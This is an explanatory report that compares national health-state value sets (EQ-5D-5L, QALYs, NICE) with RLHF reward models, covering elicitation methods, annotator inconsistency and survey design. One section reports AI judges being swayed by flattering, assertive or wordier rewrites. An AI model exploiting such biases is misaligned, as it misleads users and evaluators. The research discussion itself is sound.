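# Building population-level reward specifications for AI: lessons from health state valuation surveys

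## Value sets and reward models: how each turns people's choices into numbers

A value set is a table, or the formula behind it, that assigns a number to every state of health. Health economists build one by interviewing a sample of the public about how bad various states would be to live in. A health service then uses the numbers to work out how much good a treatment does for its price. A reward model is a trained model that similarly assigns a number to every output of an AI system. Developers build it by asking people which of two outputs is better, and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. Both methods combine the judgements of many people who disagree into one scale, which then affects many others who were not asked.

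Health economists have been doing this for longer, and in public, so there is a record of how one population-level scale was built, criticised and replaced. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on what the health service in England should fund. For years it relied on a value set that researchers had built from data collected in the early 1990s. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) recounts that researchers published a successor in 2018, independent reviewers found problems with its data and modelling, and NICE declined to use it and asked for a new study, which a different team carried out. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article from the British drug industry's trade body, reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the resulting value set.

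### From a questionnaire to a value

The scale starts from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that the non-profit foundation EuroQol develops and licenses. It is generic, meaning that a patient with migraine and a patient with cancer fill in the same form. It covers five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain/discomfort and anxiety/depression. The original version, the EQ-5D-3L of 1990, offers three levels of severity on each dimension, and the EQ-5D-5L of 2009 offers five. The questions are plain. In an extract that NICE reprinted, people tick one box to describe their pain or discomfort today as none, slight, moderate, severe or extreme.

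The five answers make a five-digit code. *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), a notice from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, gives the range as 11111 (full health) to 55555 (the worst level on every dimension). A person with slight trouble walking and no other problem is in state 21111. Five levels on five dimensions allow 3,125 codes, while the older version, with three levels, allows 243.

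A code describes a state without valuing it. One could add up the digits, but that would count a step down in walking as exactly as bad as a step down in mood, and whether it is as bad is the very thing the interviews are meant to find out. A value set therefore subtracts a separate amount for each level of each dimension:

value of a state = 1 − (loss for mobility + loss for self-care + loss for usual activities + loss for pain + loss for anxiety)

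The top level on each dimension subtracts nothing from the value of a health state. That leaves four levels on each of five dimensions, so twenty estimated amounts generate all 3,125 values. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reports a value set for England, which NICE turned down. In that set, state 11211, slight problems with usual activities and nothing else, has a value of 0.950, a loss of 0.05 from full health. State 55555, the worst level on every dimension, has a value of −0.285.

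On this scale, full health is 1 and dead is 0, so that negative number means that respondents, taken together, judged the state worse than being dead. Dead has to be exactly 0 because economists multiply these values by time, and a year that someone does not live has to count as zero.

The amounts come from members of the public, most of whom are not in the states they are valuing. For the new UK set, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*) interviewed 1,200 adults using the time trade-off, a task that finds how many years in full health a person judges equal to a longer time in a worse state. Respondents considered what they would want for themselves. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, stresses that how a health service should share out its resources is a different question,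 which people may well answer differently.

### From a value to a funding decision

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by the value of the health state in which the person lives them. Ten years at 0.7 make 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. The worst state has a value of −0.285, so ten years in it make −2.85 QALYs, and a treatment that only prolonged life in that state would count as a harm.

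POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of an invented patient, Helen. Without treatment, she lives three years in health valued at 0.61, which is 1.83 QALYs. With treatment, she lives five years in health valued at 0.97, which is 4.85 QALYs. Of the 3.02 QALYs gained, 1.08 come from better health during the three years she would have lived anyway, and 1.94 come from the two added years.

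NICE then divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it brings to get the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER. If Helen's treatment cost £90,600 more than the alternative, its ICER would be £30,000 per QALY. Since April 2026 NICE has compared the ICER with a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000. Its independent committees apply this threshold, but NICE describes cost as one of several factors and puts equal stress on the evidence that a treatment works. For the most severe conditions, NICE also multiplies the QALY gain by 1.2 or 1.7 before computing the ratio. The higher weight would raise Helen's gain from 3.02 to 5.13 QALYs.

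Neither the threshold nor the severity weights come from the interviews, in which respondents trade years of life for health and money is not involved. The threshold is a matter for government, and the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* proposed a limited power for ministers to direct NICE on it. The severity weights are NICE's own policy. The public sample therefore determines how bad the health states are relative to one another, while other, identifiable people decide what a QALY is worth and whose QALYs count extra. These layers are not perfectly separate. OHE points out that the severity weights were set using results from the old value set, so a new value set affects them. Still, someone who objects can work out which layer their objection concerns.

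### From comparisons to a reward

Reward models address a different difficulty, which is that nobody can write down in advance everything that makes a language model's answer good or bad. People are, however, fairly good at recognising the better of two answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method that uses this ability, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt and two responses and pick the response they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to many of these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

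The fitting step needs some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two options have equal scores, A gets 50% of the choices. A lead of one point gives A about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The formula also works in reverse, so if 75% of people choose A, its lead is the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.1 points.

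Annotators never see most pairs of responses, so developers train a neural network to score a response to a given prompt instead of computing the gap for each pair separately. They adjust the network to reduce a penalty summed over all the recorded choices. For each choice the penalty is log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the score of the response the annotator preferred minus the score of the other. The penalty is about 0.13 if the network scores the preferred response two points higher, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. Reducing the total penalty moves the scores towards values that make the recorded choices most likely.

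The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change its predictions. The scores have no fixed points equivalent to full health and being dead, and a score of zero does not mean "harmless" or "no better than silence". The formula also does not measure how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. If two responses are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, and every annotator picks the clean one, the share is 100% and the gap that fits it best is unlimited. If two others differ on something that matters enormously, but annotators split 60 to 40, the gap is about 0.4. A time trade-off respondent who gives up half a year out of ten shows how large their preference is, but an annotator who picks A shows only which response they prefer.

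The last step is the training of the language model itself. In the classical version the developer maximises

average reward − (1/β) × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how far the trained model's responses have drifted from those of the model before this stage. The number β controls how strongly the training optimises for reward. Halpern and colleagues also cover alternatives to RLHF that optimise the model directly on the pairwise preferences, without first converting them into a single score.

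### The two side by side

| | Value set (EQ-5D-5L, UK) | Reward model (standard RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| What is described | A health state, one of 3,125 codes | A response to a prompt, from a practically endless supply |
| Who is asked | A representative sample of UK adults | Annotators, a small group next to the people who will use the system |
| How they are asked | Each imagines living in a state and trades years of life against it | Each picks the better of two responses |
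| How answers are combined | A statistical model estimates one value per state for the whole population | A neural network learns one score per response from everybody's choices pooled |
| What fixes the scale | Full health at 1, dead at 0 | Nothing outside the choices; a one-point lead means about 73% prefer it |
| Who approves the result | An independent team checks data and modelling; NICE consults, then decides | The method has no approval step; the decision falls to the developer |
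| How it is used | It feeds the QALYs and ICERs that a committee weighs | Training changes the AI system so as to raise the score |

Each column describes one field's own practice. The analogy between them is this report's own, not an established result of health economics or AI research. Others have made related comparisons. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward goes beyond estimation and becomes a way of aggregating preferences. This brings it under social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who put most of their effort into inferring what people want from data, with reinforcement learning researchers, who tend to take the objective as given and ask how to act on it. Value sets fit the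 economists' approach. RLHF combines the two approaches by inferring an objective in one step and acting on it in the next.

The analogy is weakest in two places, and both affect how much of the health record carries over.

All 3,125 values in a value set can be printed and read. Readers can check that no state scores higher than another that is better on every dimension, and a critic who thinks the loss for severe anxiety is too small can point to the number. The 2026 interviews covered 102 states directly and a model estimated the rest, but every state is a combination of the same five dimensions. A reward model's scores cannot be listed in full, and it has to generalize much further. Halpern and colleagues identify three ways it must do so at once: from the responses that annotators saw to ones they did not, from the collected prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to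 the wider population.

However, the short list gives no value to anything outside its five dimensions, and POST reports complaints that QALYs may miss parts of mental health and social care. By contrast, an annotator comparing two whole responses can react to anything in them, including things the developer never thought to ask about and things the developer would rather not reward, such as length.

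The other weak point is how the number is used. A somewhat wrong value goes into an ICER, which a committee considers alongside the clinical evidence and may discount, whereas a somewhat wrong reward goes into an optimiser. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often and 73% of people prefer the first, which corresponds to a reward gap of one point. In the idealised solution to the training problem, with β at 1, the trained model chooses the first response over the second 73% of the time, which happens to match the split among people. With β at 5, it chooses the first more than 99% of the time, so the minority's answer almost disappears even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

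This difference is one of degree, because drug companies also respond to the numbers. OHE advises manufacturers whose products are close to a severity cut-off to model carefully how the new value set affects their case. But a company can only choose what to develop, what to measure and what to charge, and a committee still makes the decision. In RLHF, training uses the score to change the system's behaviour directly, many times over, before anyone sees the outcome.

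## Experiments that compare ways of asking people for their preferences

Time trade-off surveys ask people how many years of life they would give up for better health, and AI annotators pick one of two answers, but there are other ways to ask for preferences. Health economists have mainly used four methods, and have repeatedly found that the value a health state receives depends on the method. One example is state 21211, which means slight problems with walking and with usual activities such as work or housework, and no other problems.

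### Four questions about one health state

The standard gamble sets the state against a risk of death. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, put it to 99 students in Rotterdam. Each student imagined being 50, with a disease that would leave them in state 21211 for the 20 years they had left. The alternative was a gamble: full health for those 20 years with probability p, or immediate death with probability 1 − p. A computer varied p until the student had no preference either way. With full health at 1 and dead at 0, the gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, so

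value of the state = p

The average was 0.75. On average, then, the students would run a 25% risk of dying at once to be rid of slight problems.

The time trade-off (TTO) takes the risk away. The same students settled how many years in full health would be as good as 20 years in 21211, and

value of the state = years in full health / years in the state

This time the average was 0.665, or about 13.3 healthy years against 20.

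A visual analogue scale is a line, often drawn like a thermometer, from 0 for the worst health a person can imagine to 100 for the best. The respondent marks where the state belongs and where being dead belongs, and the analyst rescales the marks:

value of the state = (mark for the state − mark for dead) / (mark for full health − mark for dead)

Someone who rates the health state 21211 at 75 on a rating scale, with dead at 10 and full health at 100, gives it a value of 65/90, or 0.72. The respondent doesn't have to give anything up to produce this value, so economists tend to prefer methods that involve a choice, as Bleichrodt (2002) remarks in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard...*.

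In a discrete choice experiment (DCE) the respondent sees two states, say 21211 and 11221, and picks the better one. Analysts fit the Bradley–Terry formula to the choices, with a score V for each health state in place of the reward r. V is a sum of amounts for the levels of the five dimensions, and like a reward it has no natural zero or unit. If 21211 comes out 0.6 below full health, nobody can tell from that whether it is a tenth of the way to being dead or half of it. One remedy is to add "dead" as an option, and then

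value of the state = (V(state) − V(dead)) / (V(full health) − V(dead))

If dead were 4 below full health, 21211 would have a value of 3.4/4, or 0.85. The other remedy is to give each option a duration in years and calculate how much time in full health people treat as equal to a year in the state. *Valuing Wellbeing alongside Health with the Discrete Choice Experiment Method* (Wang, 2024) tested both on 4,056 members of the UK and Australian public, using a longer questionnaire on health and wellbeing. In both countries, more states were valued below dead under the design with a dead option, so the choice of anchor affects the values.

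The simple TTO cannot produce a value below zero, because nobody can accept fewer than zero healthy years. Earlier studies used a different question for states worse than dead, which could produce very large negative values that analysts rescaled to be no lower than −1. The EuroQol interview now uses a composite TTO, described in *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work* (Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019). It starts with the simple TTO question over ten years. A respondent who finds eight healthy years as good as ten years in state 21211 gives that state a value of 0.8.

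A respondent who would rather die now than live ten years in some much worse state goes on to a second stage. This stage compares ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state with a shorter life entirely in full health. If the respondent considers six healthy years as good as the longer life, they have given up four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, and the state's value is −0.4.

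One formula covers both stages if we imagine the ten extra healthy years in front of both lives from the start. Let T be the total number of healthy years, from 0 to 20, that the respondent finds as good as ten healthy years followed by ten in the state:

v = (T − 10) / 10

For 21211 in the example, T is 18, which gives 0.8 as before. At T = 10, the state is as bad as being dead. At T = 0, the respondent has no healthy years left to give up, so the value is −1, even for someone who would have given up more. This floor depends on the design. With ten healthy years followed by only five bad ones, the same reasoning gives (T − 10)/5 and a floor of −2.

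### The same people, different values

Lipman and colleagues' two averages for health state 21211 differ by only 0.085, but that could be enough to change whether NICE recommends a treatment. The benefit of a cure is measured by the distance from full health, which is 0.335 a year under TTO and 0.25 under the gamble. A cure that cost £9,000 a year would therefore have an ICER of about £26,900 per QALY under TTO and £36,000 under the gamble. Only the second is above NICE's upper limit of £35,000.

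The gap was larger for worse states (0.101 for 31221 and 0.128 for 32341). As usual, the gamble gave the higher value. DCEs also tend to give slightly higher values than TTO. *A Program of Methodological Research to Arrive at the New International EQ-5D-5L...* (Oppe, Devlin and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier Dutch pilot in which the two methods gave much the same pattern, with the DCE values consistently slightly higher.

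The gap between two American scoring systems is much wider. PROPr turns answers to the PROMIS health questionnaires into a single value based on standard gambles with the US public. The US value set for the EQ-5D-5L is based on TTO and discrete choices. In *Understanding the measurement relationship between EQ-5D-5L, PROMIS-29 and PROPr*, Mulhern, Pan and colleagues (2023) used both US systems to score 794 Australians who had filled in both questionnaires. The mean was 0.759 on the EQ-5D-5L and 0.405 on PROPr. Ten years at the group's average health would be 7.6 QALYs on the EQ-5D-5L and 4.1 on PROPr.

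This difference can't be attributed to the gamble, because gambles normally push values up and here the gamble-based score is far lower. The questionnaires also differ. PROMIS asks about sleep and fatigue, which the EQ-5D-5L does not ask about directly, and 17.5% of the sample had no problems on the EQ-5D-5L while only 1.8% reached the best PROMIS profile. The highest possible PROPr value from these answers is 0.954, not 1. Mulhern and colleagues also had to estimate one of PROPr's seven areas, cognitive function, from the others. They report generally good agreement between the two scores, but they drew their limits of agreement around the average difference, so a steady gap of 0.35 does not count as disagreement.

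### Why the gamble and the trade-off disagree

The traditional explanation was that people care less about distant years than near ones. Because the years they give up in a TTO come at the end of life, they give up too many, and TTO values come out too low. For example, if the value of T years is proportional to T^0.8, someone who is indifferent between 13.3 healthy years and 20 years in a worse health state gives that state a true value of 0.665^0.8, or 0.72, rather than 0.665. The gamble avoids this problem because both its good outcomes last equally long.

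Bleichrodt objected that this explanation assumes expected utility theory, in which people treat a 70% chance as exactly 70% and weigh gains and losses equally. He examined three ways in which people depart from this theory.

- Probability weighting. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones, with the switch at around 35%. Someone who demands a 70% chance of full health may treat it as if it were 55%. The true value of the state is then 0.55 and the gamble overstates it. TTO contains no probabilities and is unaffected.
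- Loss aversion. People feel a loss more than an equal gain. In both tasks they start from the impaired state and must risk or give up life to improve it, so they hold back, and both values rise.
- Scale compatibility. People give extra weight to whatever they are answering in. A TTO respondent answers in years, clings to years, and so gives a higher value. For the gamble the effect could go either way.

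On balance the gamble gives values that are too high, while TTO has errors in both directions that may partly cancel. Bleichrodt used this to explain why several studies had found that TTO fits people's other choices better. An interviewer can also reverse the TTO question and ask how many years in the bad state would equal a fixed number of healthy years. Bleichrodt's account implies that loss aversion should then push the value down instead of up, while scale compatibility should still push it up.

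Lipman and colleagues made the first direct test of the account. They gave each student a further series of choices about life expectancy and measured that student's own loss aversion, probability weighting and valuation of years. The median student weighed a loss twice as heavily as a gain. The corrected formula for the gamble is

value = w(p) / (w(p) + λ × w(1 − p))

where w is the weight the person gives to a probability and λ is the person's loss aversion. With λ at 2 and no distortion of probabilities, an answer of 0.75 becomes 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5), or 0.6. The full corrections, averaged over 97 students, gave this:

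| State | TTO | Gamble | TTO, corrected | Gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| 31221 | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| 32341 | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

After correction, none of the three gaps was statistically significant. Most of the correction to TTO came from loss aversion, which on its own lowered the value of 21211 from 0.665 to 0.537. Correcting only for how students valued time lowered the TTO value to 0.611, when the old explanation implied it should rise. The students' choices implied that the first year lost hurts most and each further year hurts less, which is the opposite of what the old explanation requires for years given up. *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off*, by van der Pol and Roux, found that adjusting for time preference changed TTO values by only about 0.03 on average, much less than the gaps in the table.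 *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO*, by Attema and Brouwer (2010), reports mixed support for even the simpler assumption that people give up a constant share of their remaining life, so that someone who would give up two years out of ten would give up four out of twenty.

The test has several limitations. When Lipman and colleagues fitted each student's answers with standard curves instead of using the raw measurements, the gap for 21211 stayed at about 0.10. They had to assume which outcome students took as their starting point. They also did not measure scale compatibility. Twenty-nine of the 97 students gave some state a lower value than another that was no better on any dimension and worse on at least one. The corrected values are also strange, and few people would accept some of them even where the two methods agree. For example, a value of 0.49 for slight problems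 means that half a life in full health is as good as a whole life with those problems. The Dutch national value set gives the same state 0.876.

### The pilots behind the EuroQol interview

Another possible cause is that people round or stop early. In a TTO interview, the software offers a choice, raises or lowers the number of healthy years depending on the answer, and repeats this until the respondent is indifferent. Someone who quickly says "about the same" can therefore end up at only a few values. This was the main problem when EuroQol tried to design one interview, now known as EQ-VT, for every country.

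Oppe and colleagues report pilots in eight countries between December 2010 and June 2011, with about 400 people in each. The pilots used a "lead-time" TTO, in which every question puts ten healthy years before five years in the health state being valued, so that one task could cover states better and worse than dead. In seven countries respondents sat in groups of 10 to 15, each at a screen, with interviewers on hand, while in England interviewers went to people's homes. Three countries compared variants of the task. The last column gives the share of all answers that fell on just six values (−1, 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1).

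| Where | What the researchers tried | Setting | Answers on six values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Netherlands, US | Ten healthy years, then five in the state | Groups | 63% |
| England | The same | At home, one to one | 45% |
| Argentina | Healthy years before v after the state | Groups | 67% v 65% |
| China | Ten v five healthy years in front | Groups | 60% v 62% |
| Singapore | Plain v more clearly divided display | Groups | 70% v 75% |

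Rounding alone would be tolerable, but many people gave mild states a value of 0, as bad as being dead, and severe states a value of 1. In the group settings, 26% of answers came after only one or two steps, compared with 8% in England. The researchers concluded that they could not reliably estimate a TTO model from the data. The discrete choices in the same sessions worked much better. Models from the four core countries had only three modest misorderings of levels, and their predictions for all 3,125 states correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 between countries.

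No variant of the task removed the clustering, so EuroQol tried other settings. An online study of 5,000 Dutch people compared six TTO tasks with no interviewer present, and the clustering got worse. One of the six used a different sequence of offers, and its answers clustered at different values. This is good evidence that the clusters came from the sequence of offers and not from what people thought about health.

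The last pilot tested the composite TTO in one-to-one interviews with 120 Dutch people. This time, nobody valued the mild state 12112 at or below dead. For the severe state 53555, the answers at 1 almost vanished and a new cluster appeared at the floor of −1, which makes more sense for such a state. EuroQol adopted this version, with ten TTO states and seven discrete choices per person. Because the pilot changed both the task and the setting, we can't separate their effects. The comparison between England and the group countries suggests that the interviewer mattered a good deal, although other differences between the countries may have contributed.

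Stolk and colleagues report that the interview still had problems in the first national studies, in 2012 and 2013, which included the English data that were later disputed. Values clustered, mild states received low values, and few values were below dead. About 20% of respondents valued at least one state below 55555, the worst possible state. Click logs from the software showed that some interviewers had systematically skipped the explanation of the worse-than-dead stage, and their respondents gave no negative values.

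EuroQol added practice questions and began checking interviewers while a study was still running. The checks flag an interview if, for example, the respondent finishes ten TTO tasks in under five minutes. If four of an interviewer's first ten interviews are flagged, the interviewer has to retrain, and after a second poor batch the study can drop both the interviewer and their data. Inconsistent answers and clustering fell sharply. Teams in eight countries then tested further changes to the task against a control group. Only one was kept, a screen that shows respondents the ranking their answers imply and lets them strike out states that look wrong. One in three respondents struck out at least one state. Separating the two stages, adding a ranking exercise, relabelling the healthy life and changing the sequence of offers made little difference once interviewers were doing their job properly.

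Discrete choice experiments (DCE) remained as a supplement to time trade-off (TTO). Analysts can combine both kinds of data in a hybrid model, which assumes that the DCE values equal the TTO values times a constant. The TTO data set the scale of the estimates, and the DCE data make them more precise.

### Ratings and comparisons of AI answers

Annotators can judge AI answers in similar formats. They can rate each answer by itself, say from 1 to 7, which is close to a visual analogue scale, or compare two answers, which is a discrete choice.

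In an early test, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and pairwise choices separately for the same answers and converted the ratings into choices. On 500 pairs that people judged, the two formats disagreed 59% of the time, mostly because one format gave a tie and the other a winner (45% of pairs). Only 14.2% of pairs got opposite winners. When both formats picked a winner, they agreed about two thirds of the time.

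Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, although on paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brushwork, both by rating them and by comparing them. Experts agreed with one another more when they compared, scoring 0.795 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.697 when they rated. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. But the comparisons gave only an order with arbitrary units. So Zhao and colleagues took the paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed closely, used them as fixed points, and used the comparisons to order the paintings in between. With the fixed points, two different statistical methods gave almost identical scores, with an average difference of 0.157 on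 the five-point scale. Without them, the average difference was 0.282.

That method is close to EuroQol's hybrid of TTO and discrete choices, and it shares a limitation. Experts set the fixed points by agreeing on what counts as a 2 or a 4, and the scale has no equivalent of being dead.

Judges who agree can still be wrong, because the same irrelevant feature may mislead all of them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with AI judges, which developers often use in place of people. They rewrote the losing answer in a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without improving it. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when judges compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, pairwise judges called a tie at most 7.3% of the time, while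 separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. Separate scoring is probably steadier partly because it is less sensitive, and a judge who gives nearly every answer the same mark will also miss real differences. The judges were open models that are now well behind the best, so the exact rates may not hold for current models. People could plausibly be misled in the same way, because having to choose between two things side by side may lead them to rely on any visible difference.

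### What trained models inherit

The format used to collect preferences can also affect the reward model trained on them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the same language model, and people then judged the picks against answers from a reference model. Without this selection, the language model won 33.9% of pairwise comparisons. Selection by the ratings-trained reward model raised this to 39.2%, and selection by the comparison-trained one raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained reward model did slightly better, with a gain of 5 points compared with 4.3. Each reward model beat the other when tested in its own format, so a developer who trains and tests in one format will get a result that favors that format.

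*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) asked five annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. This method resembles the time trade-off, with money in place of years. It assumes that five dollars are worth five times as much as one dollar, much as the time trade-off assumes that ten years are worth twice as much as five. Annotators said that stating an amount took them about 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing the better answer.

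The spread of stated amounts did not have the shape that the Bradley–Terry model implies. A model trained on the amounts also predicted new amounts with 56% less error than one trained on choices alone, although it had the advantage of having seen amounts before. A small experiment is more persuasive. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators which of two whole models they preferred when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts favoured the annotator's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices.

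They then trained a full language model both ways. The two versions picked the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. On pairs where one answer was better in substance, the version trained on amounts picked the preferred answer 47.2% of the time, compared with 44.8% for the version trained on plain choices. On pairs that differed in style, it was behind, 55.6% to 66.7%. Plain choices do not record how much better an answer is, so training on them gives phrasing the same weight as errors. The substance gap is small, another AI model sorted the pairs into substance and style, and no annotator paid real money. Still, the direction of the result fits what Tripathi and colleagues saw in their judges.

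### Biased measurements, or preferences made up on the spot

The methods may disagree because people already have a value for health state 21211 and each method distorts it differently. Or people may have no such value beforehand and work out an answer during the interview from whatever the question presents. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that much AI feedback is of the second kind, drawing on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion.

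If people's answers are biased, the bias should have a steady direction and shrink when researchers correct for it. Lipman and colleagues found roughly this with the gamble and the trade-off. If people construct their answers, the answers should depend on irrelevant details of the question and change when the same person answers again. The Dutch clusters that moved with the sequence of offers fit this second prediction. So does *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), in which rewording the question shifted people towards whichever rule for forming preferences the researchers had chosen and changed the reward that a model learned from their answers.

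Ghafouri and colleagues looked for drift in existing data. One annotator had rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two equivalent requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 57% to having no preference and 32% to preferences built on the spot. Because they had picked these cases for being inconsistent, the percentages don't show how common either is overall. In their other dataset, 71% of the ratings of equivalent requests stayed within 15 points of each other.

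They also found that inconsistent annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as a sign that the inconsistency is more than random noise. Part of the difference in ratings may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

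Carelessness may not explain these inconsistencies, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persist among annotators who pass attention checks. But in EuroQol's surveys, much of what had looked like confused preferences disappeared when the interviewers were better.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a very small test in which ten people repeated 75 pairwise choices between AI answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons agreed on about two thirds of the pairs where both had a winner. The two results are only roughly comparable because the tasks and the treatment of ties differ, but they suggest that changing the format may alter the choice of winner little more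 often than asking the same question again.

Each reading explains only part of the evidence. People seem to have some stable preferences before they are asked, at least about large differences. The discrete choices agreed across four countries, and strong preferences between AI answers were more likely than weak ones to be the same three days later. The strength of a preference, and the choice between two close options, depend much more on how the question is asked. The distinction matters in practice because a known bias needs correcting afterwards, while an answer constructed in response to the question has no true value to correct towards, so whoever designs the question has to defend the design itself. To tell the two apart for AI feedback, researchers would need the same people to answer in both formats, twice in each. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides part of this data, with 31,250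 human ratings and comparisons of open-ended answers, but these do not show whether a person would give the same rating again.

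## National valuation surveys: from a sample of interviews to 3,125 values

The new UK value set is based on only one of these methods, the composite time trade-off. Most countries also collect discrete choices and combine the two, as the rejected English study did. Critics had objected to that combination in particular, so the new study's steering group dropped it. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rest of the plan, including the rules for choosing a statistical model. The journal accepted the paper in August 2023, a month before the interviews ended. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* reports the results.

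### Finding 1,200 people

The team planned to recruit volunteers through letters to selected postcodes, social media posts, paid Facebook adverts, local websites and word of mouth. Volunteers filled in a short survey about themselves, and the team chose participants from among them to meet quotas for each kind of person. Each participant received £50.

Within each of the four nations, the quotas combined sex with three age bands (18 to 40, 41 to 64, and 65 or over). Separate quotas for the whole sample covered ethnicity (White or non-White) and postcode deprivation. Because these quotas were separate, the sample could have the right shares of older people and non-White people but very few older non-White people.

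The planned sample was proportional to the populations of the four nations, with 1,010 people from England, 100 from Scotland, 57 from Wales and 33 from Northern Ireland. With ten tasks each, the 33 people from Northern Ireland would give 330 answers spread over 102 health states, far too few to tell whether people there value health differently. The agencies that assess treatments in the four nations had not asked for extra interviews in the smaller nations.

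The earlier English researchers had instead drawn 2,220 addresses at random and got a response from 47.7% of them. Critics called this rate low and pointed out that the sample did not look representative on age, sex or ethnicity. The new method fixes that mismatch, but nobody can calculate its response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw an advert and ignored it. Rowen and colleagues accept this and argue that mixed recruitment reaches a wider range of people. That may be right, but people who volunteer for a paid interview about illness and death could differ from those who don't in ways that no quota covers.

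Respondents could choose between a video call and a meeting in person; 1,102 took part by video and 98 in person. In an earlier pilot, the team found that the interview mode did not change the values, though video interviews had lower data quality in some respects. People who preferred video differed in age, sex and ethnicity from those who preferred to meet, so offering only one mode would have skewed the sample.

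### Inside the interview

Respondents first filled in the EQ-5D-5L about their own health, which also taught them its wording. The interviewer then explained the time trade-off using a practice case of mobility problems that require a wheelchair. A second practice case was either better or worse than the first, so everyone saw both the ordinary task and the version for states worse than dead. After three more practice states (one mild, one severe and one hard to imagine), each respondent valued ten states in random order.

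The team planned for about 13 interviewers, many of them PhD students and researchers, with about 100 interviews each. The English study had used 48, and critics had found that values depended partly on who was asking. Each new interviewer did at least ten pilot interviews, which the team left out of the final data. After that, EuroQol's standard checks flagged an interview if any of four things happened:

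- the interviewer did not explain the worse-than-dead task in the first practice question;
- the first practice question took under three minutes;
- the ten real tasks took under five minutes;
- the respondent valued 55555, the worst state, at least 0.5 higher than the state they valued lowest.

If 40% or more of an interviewer's interviews were flagged, the team discarded that data and retrained the interviewer. Three of the four flags concern how the interview went, and only the last concerns the values. The team chose this emphasis because researchers have no agreed test for a bad answer, and an odd answer may be a real preference. The team therefore measured how often respondents gave a worse state a higher value, but did not remove anyone for it.

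Respondents largely decided which of their own values to exclude. At the end of the interview, they saw EuroQol's screen with the ranking their answers implied, and pointed out any state whose value they would now reconsider. The interviewer did not ask for a new value. The analysts deleted the old one and kept the person's other answers.

This is easier to defend than a rule that analysts apply afterwards, because the person who gave the answer decides whether it was a mistake. But if people mostly reconsider values that now strike them as too low, deleting those values pushes the average up, and without a second answer nobody can check whether that is the case. The team planned to run its model with and without the deleted values to see how much they affected the results.

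### Why about 1,000 people

Most EQ-5D-5L studies interview about 1,000 people. EuroQol's designers derived this number from the model they expected to fit. Estimating the model's twenty amounts takes at least 21 valued states, and the designers chose 86 to leave a wide margin.

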